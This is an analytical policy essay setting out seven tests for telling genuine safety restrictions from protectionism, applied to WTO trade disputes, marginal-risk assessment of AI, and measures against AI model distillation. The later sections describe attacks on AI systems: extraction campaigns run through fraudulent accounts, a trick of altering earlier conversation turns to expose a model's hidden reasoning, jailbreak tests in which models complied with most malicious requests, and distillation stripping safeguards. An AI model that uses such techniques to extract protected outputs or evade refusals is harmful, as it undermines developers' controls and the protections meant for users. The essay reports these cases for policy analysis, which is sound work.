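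The United States and Canada used this agreement in the 1990s to challenge Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. A panel found Europe inconsistent because it did not restrict natural hormones in other foods. One egg contained about 1,750 nanograms of estrogen, while 500 grams of beef from a treated steer contained about 11. The Appellate Body reversed this finding, reasoning that reducing the hormones that occur naturally in food would require a huge intrusion into people's lives, while a ban on adding them to cattle would not. It also found that the ban's history showed genuine concern about health. Europe still lost because its scientific evidence was inadequate. Judges can therefore reject a rule without finding that its purpose was protection. Europe kept the ban, accepted years of retaliatory tariffs and eventually agreed to admit more hormone-free beef.

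In Australia–Salmon (1998), the Appellate Body accepted the accusation of inconsistency against Australia, which had banned imports of uncooked salmon since 1975 to protect its own fish from disease. It ruled that Australia had not properly assessed how likely each disease was to arrive and spread, or how much milder measures would reduce the risk. Yet Australia allowed in frozen herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which seemed at least as dangerous, and the judges saw this difference in treatment as a warning sign of disguised protection. They also noted that a 1995 draft report had recommended admitting Canadian salmon under conditions, that the 1996 final report had reversed this without adequate explanation, and that Australia did not strictly control the movement of salmon within the country.

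Sykes doubts that comparing different products is very useful. Two products can carry the same risk and still deserve different rules, because people consume different amounts of them or because only one has a good substitute. He trusts comparisons between domestic and foreign makers of the same product, as in the gasoline case, where more of the relevant facts are the same. His doubts apply more to the eggs than to the bait. Fishermen put bait herring straight into the water, while people eat most imported salmon, so the bait looks like the more direct route for disease even though it had the looser rule.

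### National security

These methods are weakest when a government says it acted for national security. Article XXI of the GATT lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including trade in arms or military supplies and "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that the words "which it considers" leave the whole matter to the government taking the action. If so, any country could shield any industry by calling it vital to its security. In 1975 Sweden limited shoe imports on the ground that it needed its own shoemakers in case of war.

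No WTO panel ruled on the security exception until 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its exports from crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia answered that the panel had no right to review a security decision, and the United States agreed. The panel in Russia–Traffic in Transit rejected that view. It treated the existence of an emergency as a question of fact and defined the term broadly enough to cover armed conflict, serious tension and general instability around a state. A government could mostly define its own security interests, but it had to do so in good faith and could not simply relabel a trade interest as a security interest. Its measures also had to be plausible as protection of those interests.

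Russia then won, because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency and the transit limits were not too remote from it. The panel did not ask whether a milder measure would have worked, so a government in a real crisis has to meet a far lower standard than Brazil or Korea did.

The American steel tariffs failed at an earlier step. In 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum, including imports from allies, under a law that allows limits on imports that threaten national security. The defense secretary, James Mattis, had written that the military needed only about 3 percent of American production of each metal. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained. In December 2022 the panels hearing their complaints held that worldwide overproduction of metal, the main problem the United States described, was not an emergency in international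 relations, so they never had to decide whether the tariffs helped national security.

The Biden administration rejected the rulings, said the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's security decisions, and kept the tariffs. In January 2023 it appealed to the Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A panel's ruling is not binding while an appeal is pending. In 2025 President Trump raised the steel tariff to 50 percent for most countries.

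Importers had little more success in American courts. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge to the law behind the tariffs. That law requires officials to consider how foreign competition affects "the economic welfare of individual domestic industries" when they judge a threat to national security. A government can therefore satisfy it partly by showing that an industry is losing sales, which is a reason for protection but does not by itself show harm to anyone else.

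## Seven tests for a restriction

Each of the following seven tests comes from a legal doctrine or from the historical cases above, though no court or agency applies them as a set. Together they cover what a restriction achieves, what burdens it imposes and who benefits from it.

| Test | Question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Is there a named harm to people other than the firms the rule shields, a path to it, and evidence? | WTO rules that require a risk assessment |
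| Availability | Would the rule reduce access to the dangerous thing, given leaks and substitutes? | American rules on foreign availability; smuggled British machines |
| Even-handedness | Does the rule bind everyone who poses the same risk, its backers included? | The gasoline and clove cigarette rulings |
| Narrowness | Would a milder rule do as well? | *Dean Milk v. Madison*; the Korean beef ruling |
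| Gain | Who profits, and would the backers accept a version without the profit? | Yandle's bootleggers; the theory of raising rivals' costs |
| Expiry | Is there an end date or a measurable trigger for ending the rule? | Mill's condition for infant industries; the tinplate clause of 1890 |
| Independence | Who decides, and on what published evidence? | Pesticide makers' selective disclosure; the Pentagon's unpublished data on Soviet savings |

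Other tools for judging AI policy have a different purpose. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores how strongly a proposal emphasizes each of five goals: safety, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust and industrial policy. A legislator can use it to see quickly whether a bill is mostly about cybersecurity or mostly about jobs. Its designers deliberately chose not to score whether a bill would work, so a protectionist bill written in the language of safety could score well on safety.

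### Harm and marginal risk

Someone who proposes a restriction should be able to name the people at risk, the sequence of events that would hurt them, and the evidence for each step. Incident records, experiments and forecasts with stated assumptions count as evidence. The test can wrongly fail a restriction meant to prevent a rare disaster, because there are no incidents to count until the disaster happens. It can also wrongly pass a restriction when a vivid and true story about a danger leads people to overlook how little the restricted product adds to it.

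*Marginal risk* is the harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) used the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* to ask how much open-weight models add to what criminals can do with closed models or a web search. In their six-step method, the analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk and the existing defenses, presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

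"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", published in February 2024, checked seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. The paper noted that this did not make the six studies wrong, but none of them was enough to show that open models had increased the risk. Its own preliminary analyses suggested that open models added little to the danger of attackers finding software flaws automatically, but a great deal to the making of fake sexual images of real people, since anyone could adapt an image model to a particular victim and run it on a phone or laptop. Models have become far better at finding software flaws since then, so someone would have to repeat that analysis before using it today.

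*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends quantifying marginal risk by first estimating the risk without AI, mostly from historical frequencies and incident reports, and then estimating each step of the attack again with AI. Suppose criminals attempt ten attacks a year, a successful attack does $500 million of damage, and an AI model raises the chance of success from 2 to 3 percent. The existing risk is $100 million a year and the marginal risk is $50 million. A rule that kept the model from every criminal would prevent only the $50 million.

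*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that analysts should state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The result depends heavily on the *baseline*, the situation the analyst compares with. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers variously use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. Comparing each model with the best one already available has a serious flaw, because small increases in risk can add up. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster starts at 1 percent and officials accept any model that adds less than half a percentage point. They would accept ten models in a row that each add 0.4 points, which would raise the chance to 5 percent. The *International AI Safety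 Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and advises companies and regulators to fix a tolerable level of risk before they measure any increase.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had safety policies that referred to competitors' models when judging added risk. Some of these policies let the company weaken its safeguards if a competitor released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues found it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had killed more people. They also doubted that companies can judge one another's safeguards accurately. Some harms, they pointed out, such as those from bad medical advice, grow with the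 number of users, so a second careless company makes them worse.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects to marginal risk assessment altogether, as a way of excusing oneself because everyone else is doing it. This objection is stronger against a company choosing its own safeguards than against a government considering a restriction. The government needs to know what the restriction would change, which is a marginal question, but it can also bind all the companies at once, so it needs two baselines. Comparing with a world before modern AI shows whether the total risk has become intolerable, while comparing with what people can already get shows how much a particular rule could achieve. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean, and recommends that they state it.

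Analysts also have to decide which version of a product to test. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that for open-weight models it should be the most dangerous version a skilled attacker could make by retraining, because attackers can remove the safeguards. They would give the most scrutiny to models that surpass the best closed ones and only light scrutiny to those well behind them. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which would benefit from light scrutiny of models behind the frontier.

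OpenAI ran a worst-case test before releasing an open-weight model, according to its own account in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). It retrained its model for harmful tasks and compared the result with Chinese open models that it had not retrained. This was a cautious choice because it would tend to overstate the risk that OpenAI's release added.

### What counts as evidence in the other six tests

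**Availability.** This test depends on whether enough substitutes of comparable quality exist outside the rule's reach, a standard also used in American export rules. Other evidence includes the substitutes' prices, smugglers' fees and records of who obtained the item despite the rule. A low smuggling fee, such as the 25 percent that British machine exporters paid, suggests that officials catch little of what is smuggled.

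A single answer can mislead, because different people have different substitutes. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this for AI developers that withhold a model's weights. If an actor finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is

e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative annual rates of finding a substitute are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, 39 percent of the adversaries and 50 percent of the defenders would still lack a substitute, and after two years 15 and 25 percent. At these rates, withholding the model would delay defenders more than the adversaries who worry officials most. The policy might still be worthwhile because it would keep the model from casual criminals who have no other source. Nobody has measured these rates, but Commey's analysis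 shows which quantities a review should estimate.

**Even-handedness** can mostly be judged by reading who the rule covers and who it exempts. In the clove cigarette case, trade judges asked whether the law was "even handed", according to a case summary in the legal database Tobacco Control Laws. But identical duties can have unequal effects, since a $20 million audit is trivial for a large company and ruinous for a small one. Different duties can also be fair if the risks differ, as with the hormones that occur naturally in eggs and those that farmers give to cattle.

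To show that a rule is too broad, a critic has to name a milder one that would work. The best evidence is that someone already uses the milder rule for a similar problem, as Korea did when it policed fraud in other foods through inspections. A milder rule is easy to imagine, so the **narrowness** test misleads when nobody asks who would enforce that rule and at what cost. Maine's ban on live baitfish survived because there was no workable way to inspect the fish.

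**Gain** covers money that a restriction's backers stand to make through higher prices, longer patents or the departure of competitors. Officials can learn more about motives by asking a company that says it wants a standard for safety to license its patented design cheaply, pay for small firms' testing or accept the same duty on its own products. If it agrees, profit was probably not its only reason for backing the standard. A refusal is weaker evidence, because the company may simply think the request too expensive. Officials should apply the same test to a rule's opponents, because they have interests too, as London's machine makers did in the debate over Britain's export ban.

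An end date helps only if the rule stops on that date unless someone acts to renew it. By contrast, an item stayed on CoCom's list until every member agreed to remove it. A measurable trigger for ending a rule needs to be something the protected firms cannot bring about themselves. The tinplate clause of 1890 set an output target, which the tariff itself helped the industry reach. The **expiry** test misleads when the danger is permanent. Asbestos does not become safer with time, so a ban on it needs periodic review of the evidence but no end date.

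**Independence** requires a decision-maker with nothing to gain and evidence that outsiders can check. The people who know most about a product often work for its makers, so barring everyone with a connection would exclude much of the expertise. Disclosure is a more practical standard. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticized an article calling for evidence-based AI policy because five of its seventeen authors had ties to technology companies that the article did not list. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, listed affiliations that included Meta and Hugging Face, which release or host open models. Officials sometimes have to keep evidence secret, especially about weapons, but they can show it to outside experts with security clearances.

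### The decision rule

The tests gather the information for a sum:

net benefit = harm avoided − compliance cost − lost competition

Harm avoided is the marginal risk the rule removes, minus any new harm it causes, such as deaths among people who switch to heroin when pills are restricted. It should also include irreversible losses the rule prevents, which are separate in Commey's model. Compliance cost includes government spending on enforcement. Lost competition is the value lost when prices rise, choice shrinks or invention slows. The extra money customers pay the protected firm is a transfer, which leaves the total unchanged if every dollar counts equally. Someone who gives company profits no weight should subtract it too.

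In this invented example, the sprinkler manufacturer from the opening section lobbies for a safety law to increase its sales. The law would make 5,000 hotels install sprinklers. A system costs $10,000 a year to supply. Hotels would pay $12,000 a year if they could choose among approved makers, but $20,000 if the law named the manufacturer's patented model, which works slightly better. The figures below are in millions of dollars a year.

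| | Tall hotels, any approved sprinkler | Tall hotels, patented sprinkler only | Roadside motels, any approved sprinkler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire losses without the law | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Harm avoided | 120 | 122 | 24 |
| Compliance cost | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Lost competition | 15 | 35 | 15 |
| Net benefit | 55 | 37 | −41 |
| Sprinkler makers' extra profit | 10 | 50 | 10 |

The law requiring sprinklers in tall hotels is worth having even if the manufacturer cares only about money. Requiring them in motels would be a bad law even if a sincere campaigner proposed it, because guests there can already walk out of their rooms into the parking lot. Sprinkler makers earn the same from either law.

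The patented version also has a positive net benefit, but it is $18 million a year smaller than the milder law's. A government should therefore compare a restriction with its best alternative as well as with doing nothing. The results also depend on whether the total includes the makers' profit. Without it, the milder law's net benefit falls from $55 million to $45 million, and the patented version goes from a gain of $37 million to a loss of $13 million.

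Motive is not part of the calculation, but it affects how far officials should trust the figures used in it. Suppose the manufacturer tells them that motel fires cost $160 million a year. The law would then appear to prevent $96 million of harm, for a net benefit of $31 million. Officials who know that their source would profit should work out how wrong the figure could be before the answer changes. The law has to prevent $65 million of harm to break even, which requires fire losses of at least $108 million. If losses were more than about a third lower than claimed, the law would not be worth having. A count by fire departments would settle the question. The same check shows that the law for tall hotels would still be worth having if losses were 45 percent lower than claimed.

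### The earlier cases

In the table below, "yes" means the evidence on that test favors the restriction, and a dash means the test does not apply.

| Case | Harm | Availability | Even-handedness | Narrowness | Gain | Expiry | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British machinery ban | No | Partly | — | — | No | No | Partly |
| American tinplate duty, 1890 | No | — | — | — | No | Partly | No |
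| American encryption limits, 1990s | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Proposed ban on new uranium enrichers, 2004 | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| CFC treaty, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal of generic OxyContin, 2013 | Partly | No | Partly | Unclear | No | No | Partly |
| American ban on clove cigarettes, 2009 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

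The encryption limits get a "yes" for gain because the officials who wanted them earned nothing from them and American sellers lost money. They did badly on availability because foreign products were easy to buy, and on narrowness because the looser rules of 2000 still controlled the buyers that mattered most. Washington gets a "yes" for gain on enrichment because it eventually accepted criteria that newcomers could meet, although the established enrichers would have profited from its original proposal.

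The CFC treaty gets a "yes" for expiry because it requires its members to reassess the limits at least every four years. It gets an "unclear" for gain because DuPont's motive is still disputed.

The clove ban did well on narrowness but badly on even-handedness. Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, reported that the original panel found Indonesia had not shown the ban to be stricter than it needed to be. The ban's flaw was that it exempted menthol, so a wider rule would have served the purpose better. This combination is easy to overlook because critics of a rule usually want less of it.

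The tests do not matter equally, so adding up the marks would be a mistake. The machinery ban and the tinplate duty had no safety rationale, so good marks on the other tests could not have made them safety rules. A restriction that does badly on availability prevents little harm, even if its backers are sincere, while one that does badly only on expiry may be excellent for its first ten years.

The table also cannot prove that the tests work. The seven cases were chosen mostly because they are famous and well documented, and a random sample of restrictions might look quite different. Several of the tests come from these cases, so they naturally fit them. The marks are disputable judgments made by people who already knew how each case turned out. A real trial would have reviewers score many new restrictions and compare the scores with the results years later.

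### Gaming the tests

Companies that know the tests can prepare for them. They can add an end date that lawmakers routinely extend, pay for studies, or propose a rule that applies to everyone but costs their competitors most. Some of this would be harmless, because the public gets a better rule even if a company accepts it for its own products and licenses its patents cheaply just to look sincere. Manipulating the evidence is a greater danger because every term in the sum depends on it. Independence is therefore the most important test to protect, and a backer that refuses to release its data should not benefit from the resulting doubt.

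Opponents of a rule can also game the tests by demanding proof that nobody can yet supply. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by insisting that the science was unsettled. They also quote Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, who argued against departing from existing regulation until officials understand the marginal risks of AI. Kapoor and colleagues had said that their method was not enough on its own to decide about releases, since it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers. When evidence is missing, the harm test has no result yet, so the gap counts neither for nor against the rule, and the useful question is how to fill it.

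### Acting before the evidence is in

Some dangers may be so severe that waiting for evidence would mean letting the disaster happen. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the year before the NASA-led panel reported ozone losses. Someone applying the harm test strictly in the early 1980s might have rejected limits that turned out to be right.

The decision rule can account for a small chance of a huge loss. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $1 billion a year, which would justify an expensive rule. But nobody can observe a probability like that. A backer who says one in a thousand and a critic who says one in a million may have equally little evidence. Anyone could justify any restriction this way by naming a large enough disaster, including a restriction that removes a competitor.

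A temporary delay is easier to justify than a permanent ban, provided that people learn something in the meantime. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that releasing a product would cause $50 billion of irreversible damage, and that waiting a year to study it costs the public $300 million. If the study has a 40 percent chance of detecting a real danger, waiting prevents an expected loss of

2% × 40% × $50 billion = $400 million

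and is worthwhile, ignoring false alarms. If the study has only a 20 percent chance, waiting prevents $200 million and costs more than it saves. A delay during which nobody studies anything prevents the harm for a year at most, and it still protects whoever is already selling.

Casper and colleagues offer a similar answer for AI. They distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they work. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt duties to register models, document tests and report incidents, because these duties produce the missing evidence. They consider the burden light, since the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding of these things. The burden would be heavier for a small company that has made no such promise, so it matters where lawmakers set the threshold for these duties.

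When a risk is severe but unproven, the harm test can be met with a plausible path to harm and a stated probability instead of a record of incidents. In return, the expiry and independence tests should be stricter. The rule should have a short term, during which a named body studies the danger and publishes what it finds. A backer who accepts the precaution but refuses these conditions is asking for a permanent rule even though the missing evidence may still be found.

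## Restrictions on distillation

American companies and officials have taken or proposed measures against distillation, from contract clauses to sanctions. Supporters mostly give two safety reasons: copied models lose their safeguards, and copying weakens the controls on chips. Addressing the first problem requires a rule that covers every careless developer, while addressing the second requires one aimed at China, so a single measure rarely does both well.

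### What a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. A developer that has full access to a stronger model (the *teacher*) can train a weaker one (the *student*) to match all of these probabilities. It adjusts the student to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ p(x) × log q(x)

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) is the student's. Customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text. They can still train the student to expect x*, the token that the teacher actually wrote, by minimizing

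−log q(x*)

Averaged over enough answers, the second quantity equals the first, so a copier can make up for the missing probabilities by collecting more text.

Developers build a model in two phases. In *pre-training*, it learns to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. *Post-training* then refines it in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model imitates good solutions, and in *reinforcement learning*, it attempts problems and earns a reward for solving them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways to use a teacher model in these phases.

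| What the teacher does | Training stage | What the student gets |
|---|---|---|
| Writes new questions, tasks and answers | Pre-training and fine-tuning | Knowledge and worked solutions |
| Writes out its reasoning step by step | Pre-training and fine-tuning | Methods for solving problems |
| Removes errors and junk from training data | Pre-training and fine-tuning | Cleaner data |
| Grades the student's attempts | Reinforcement learning | A signal of which attempts succeeded |

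Most large developers use distillation on their own models. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Google trained its Gemma 3 models partly by having them imitate a larger one. DeepSeek and Nvidia train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, then use them all to teach one student. The teachers score every token the student writes, which gives it far more guidance than a single reward for a whole attempt. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that a similar method used about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and gave better results. CNAS notes that OpenAI sells distillation tools to its customers. Anthropic also calls the technique legitimate, but complains about who uses it and how they get access.

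### Campaigns against American models

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that hid their identities. In June, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had run a larger campaign between 22 April and 5 June, using almost 25,000 accounts.

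Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the first 16 million exchanges totaled between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. The table applies the resulting average per exchange to each company. This gives only a rough guide because exchanges vary in length.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion |
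| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 122 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 270 to 720 billion |

The alleged Alibaba campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make. That helps explain why companies find such campaigns hard to spot.

Outsiders cannot check these counts. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network data, payment methods and, in Moonshot's case, account details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, though Google did not name the companies behind them. Some support comes from Lambert, a critic, who explains in *How distillation is used today* that Chinese models sometimes call themselves Claude because their developers trained them on Claude's answers.

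Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents and found much open use of outputs from American models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's models to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A January 2026 policy package from eight Chinese government agencies encourages distillation in manufacturing but contains no instruction to distill American models.

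The review shows that the practice is common and that Chinese researchers do not hide it. It is not evidence of the fraudulent accounts, since people running those accounts are unlikely to publish papers about them.

### How much a copier gains

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. The research group estimated that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation makes each unit of a copier's compute go *g* times as far, the gap that remains is

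10 ÷ g

so a threefold saving would cut a tenfold gap to about 3.3. Epoch AI's weak guess, in its own description, is that distillation narrows the gap several times without closing it.

The evidence on distillation is patchy. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens, but it used other methods besides distillation. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models distilled from it. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Distilled models may also do better on the tests their developers targeted than on other tasks.

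*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic compared student models trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 with students trained only on summaries of it. The student with the full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and the student with summaries scored 71.8 percent. Hiding the reasoning therefore made distillation less effective, but the student with summaries still did well. To measure the whole gain from distillation, Anthropic would also need the student's score before distillation.

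CNAS, which wants strong action, admits that nobody can isolate the effect of distillation on Chinese models. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It would also need the model and training data held by the Chinese developers, and the distilled outputs, which passed through several American companies. Comparing finished models does not isolate the effect either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and mathematics and lag on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would a sensible decision to use scarce compute on the skills that customers pay for.

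CNAS fills the gap by inferring that companies in a cutthroat market would not keep distilling unless it were worthwhile. That is probably right, but distillation can be worthwhile and still explain little of a company's progress. CNAS also states that if the tokens from the first three campaigns were split equally, each share would exceed the 6.4 billion in R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". An equal share would be about 8 to 21 times as much, but the shares were far from equal, and by the estimates above, DeepSeek's was smaller than the R1 data.

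Lambert thinks the effect of distillation is shrinking. It helps most early in post-training, especially when a model enters a field where American labs are far ahead. After that, a developer must still generate and filter more data and then run extensive reinforcement learning, which accounts for a growing share of a model's final performance. He also doubts that Claude Fable 5 had any effect on Kimi K3, despite Michael Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot. Fable 5 came out in June, only weeks before K3, and Anthropic had to disable it worldwide on 12 June after the Commerce Department restricted it.

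In the 1920s, unwritten skill protected German chemical firms such as BASF for years after they had lost their patents. Distillation seems to weaken that kind of protection. A student model trained on enough worked solutions can pick up habits that no engineer at the company that built the teacher model could write down. Distillation can also start soon after a model's release. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But the copier doesn't learn how to run a large reinforcement-learning program or design an efficient model, so unwritten skill still gives a leading firm some protection, though less than it gave BASF.

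### Whether copied models lose their safeguards

Anthropic's first safety argument is that distilled copies of its models could hurt people. It says its own systems stop users from getting help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and that copies are unlikely to keep those protections. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Zhipu, for example, of distilling the cyber skills of leading American models.

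Distillation can plausibly produce a model that lacks the original's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate filters that run on the provider's computers, so training on the original model's answers doesn't copy them. Others come from training the original model to refuse some requests. Someone who distills it by asking for computer code will collect few refusals, so the new model will have few examples from which to learn to refuse.

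Tests have found weak safeguards in Chinese models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing body of the US Commerce Department, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The Commerce Department also promotes American AI abroad, but the gap is too large to be explained by that interest.

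The result does not show that distillation was the cause. Earlier that year, researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products, and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on several models. DeepSeek's R1 failed on all of them, and Meta's Llama 3.1, an American model, failed on 96 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview failed on only 26 percent. The difference seems to come mainly from how much work each developer put into safeguards.

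*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), by Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues, makes a more direct comparison. They tested models that DeepSeek had made by training other companies' open models on R1's answers, and found them less safe than the original models. So distillation can weaken a model's existing safeguards. But a developer can restore them with further safety training if it wants to, and a Chinese lab that starts from its own unguarded model has no safeguards to lose.

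Distillation therefore adds to the risk mostly by speeding it up. A developer that neglects safeguards would release a badly guarded model anyway, and copying may make that model more capable or bring it out sooner. Lambert, who opposes government action, accepts that the worry is meaningful for the narrow cyber skills of Claude Mythos, a version of Anthropic's most capable model that the company restricts to selected users. He adds that outsiders had already gained unauthorized access to Mythos, which is a much quicker way to get those skills than training a copy. He thinks a company with a truly dangerous capability should not sell access to it at all.

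A rule based on this argument would require safeguards for every capable model, whoever made it and however they trained it. Distillation can produce a dangerous model even when the original model's developer permits it, and a developer who distills without permission may still take enough care to make a safe one.

### Whether copying weakens chip controls

The second argument, which Amodei made in July, is about national security. Chip controls achieve less if Chinese labs can get the benefit of American compute by querying American models. Reuters quoted a former Alibaba engineer describing a similar benefit for Chinese teams, which can reuse the result of one expensive query by keeping the answer and training on it.

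Epoch AI's estimate supports a limited version of the argument, since a threefold saving is large compared with what most policies achieve. Sources disagree about how much of China's progress is due to distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it just one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

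Anthropic argued in February that China's rapid progress is not evidence that chip controls fail, because the progress depends "in significant part" on copying. This may be true, but it makes the case for chip controls hard to test. Supporters can cite slow Chinese progress as evidence that the controls work, and can attribute fast progress to distillation and call for stronger controls.

The other steps between distillation and harm also need evidence for each company. DeepSeek has the best-documented military use. CNAS cites reports that Chinese military and security bodies, including a unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, use its models. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the first three companies.

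Better evidence on how much distillation helps Chinese labs may arrive soon. In October Anthropic announced that new technical blocks had cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation is the main reason Chinese labs keep up, the models they train from now on should fall further behind. The test will be imperfect, because Washington tightened its chip rules the following month and distillers can turn to other American models.

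### Rules that companies set

The table marks each measure on the seven tests, in the same way as the earlier cases.

| Measure | Harm | Availability | Even-handedness | Narrowness | Gain | Expiry | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract bans on competing models | No | — | — | — | No | No | No |
| Technical blocks on extraction | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | — | No |
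| Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | No | No | No |
| White House memorandum, April 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Security advisory, September 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | — | Partly |
| H.R. 8283 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Sanctions on Chinese developers | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |

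OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic bars training competing systems without permission. These clauses have no safety rationale of their own. Anthropic's clause stops an American start-up with excellent safeguards from training a rival on Claude's answers without permission, but Anthropic could give that permission to a careless company. The clauses should be judged as a way to reward invention. They may be worth having on that ground because, as in the dye example, some products would never exist if others could copy them at once.

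Technical blocks do better because they apply to what a customer does, whatever its nationality, and leave ordinary answers available. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains the main one. Claude's reasoning reaches customers in encrypted form, and distillers had found they could expose it by changing earlier parts of a conversation. Claude now rejects such changes. The block applied at first only to new accounts on most of Claude's recent models, and then to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Some honest developers have had to rewrite their software or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, which can cost more.

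Anthropic also uses automatic filters to detect extraction attempts. According to 许, the filters flag fewer than 0.1 percent of innocent requests, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that such filters block. Even a low error rate can affect many honest customers. If 1 request in 1,000 came from a distiller and the filter caught every one, an error rate of 0.1 percent would mean that about half of the blocked requests were innocent.

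The effect of the reported 90 to 99 percent cut depends on where in that range it falls. Epoch AI thinks about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill a model like R1. By the estimates above, a 90 percent cut would have left MiniMax with 12 to 33 billion tokens, well above that amount, while a 99 percent cut would have left it with 1.2 to 3.3 billion. Anthropic is the only source for the reported cut, and it calls the evidence early. It also warns that distillers will move to other providers unless those providers adopt similar defenses.

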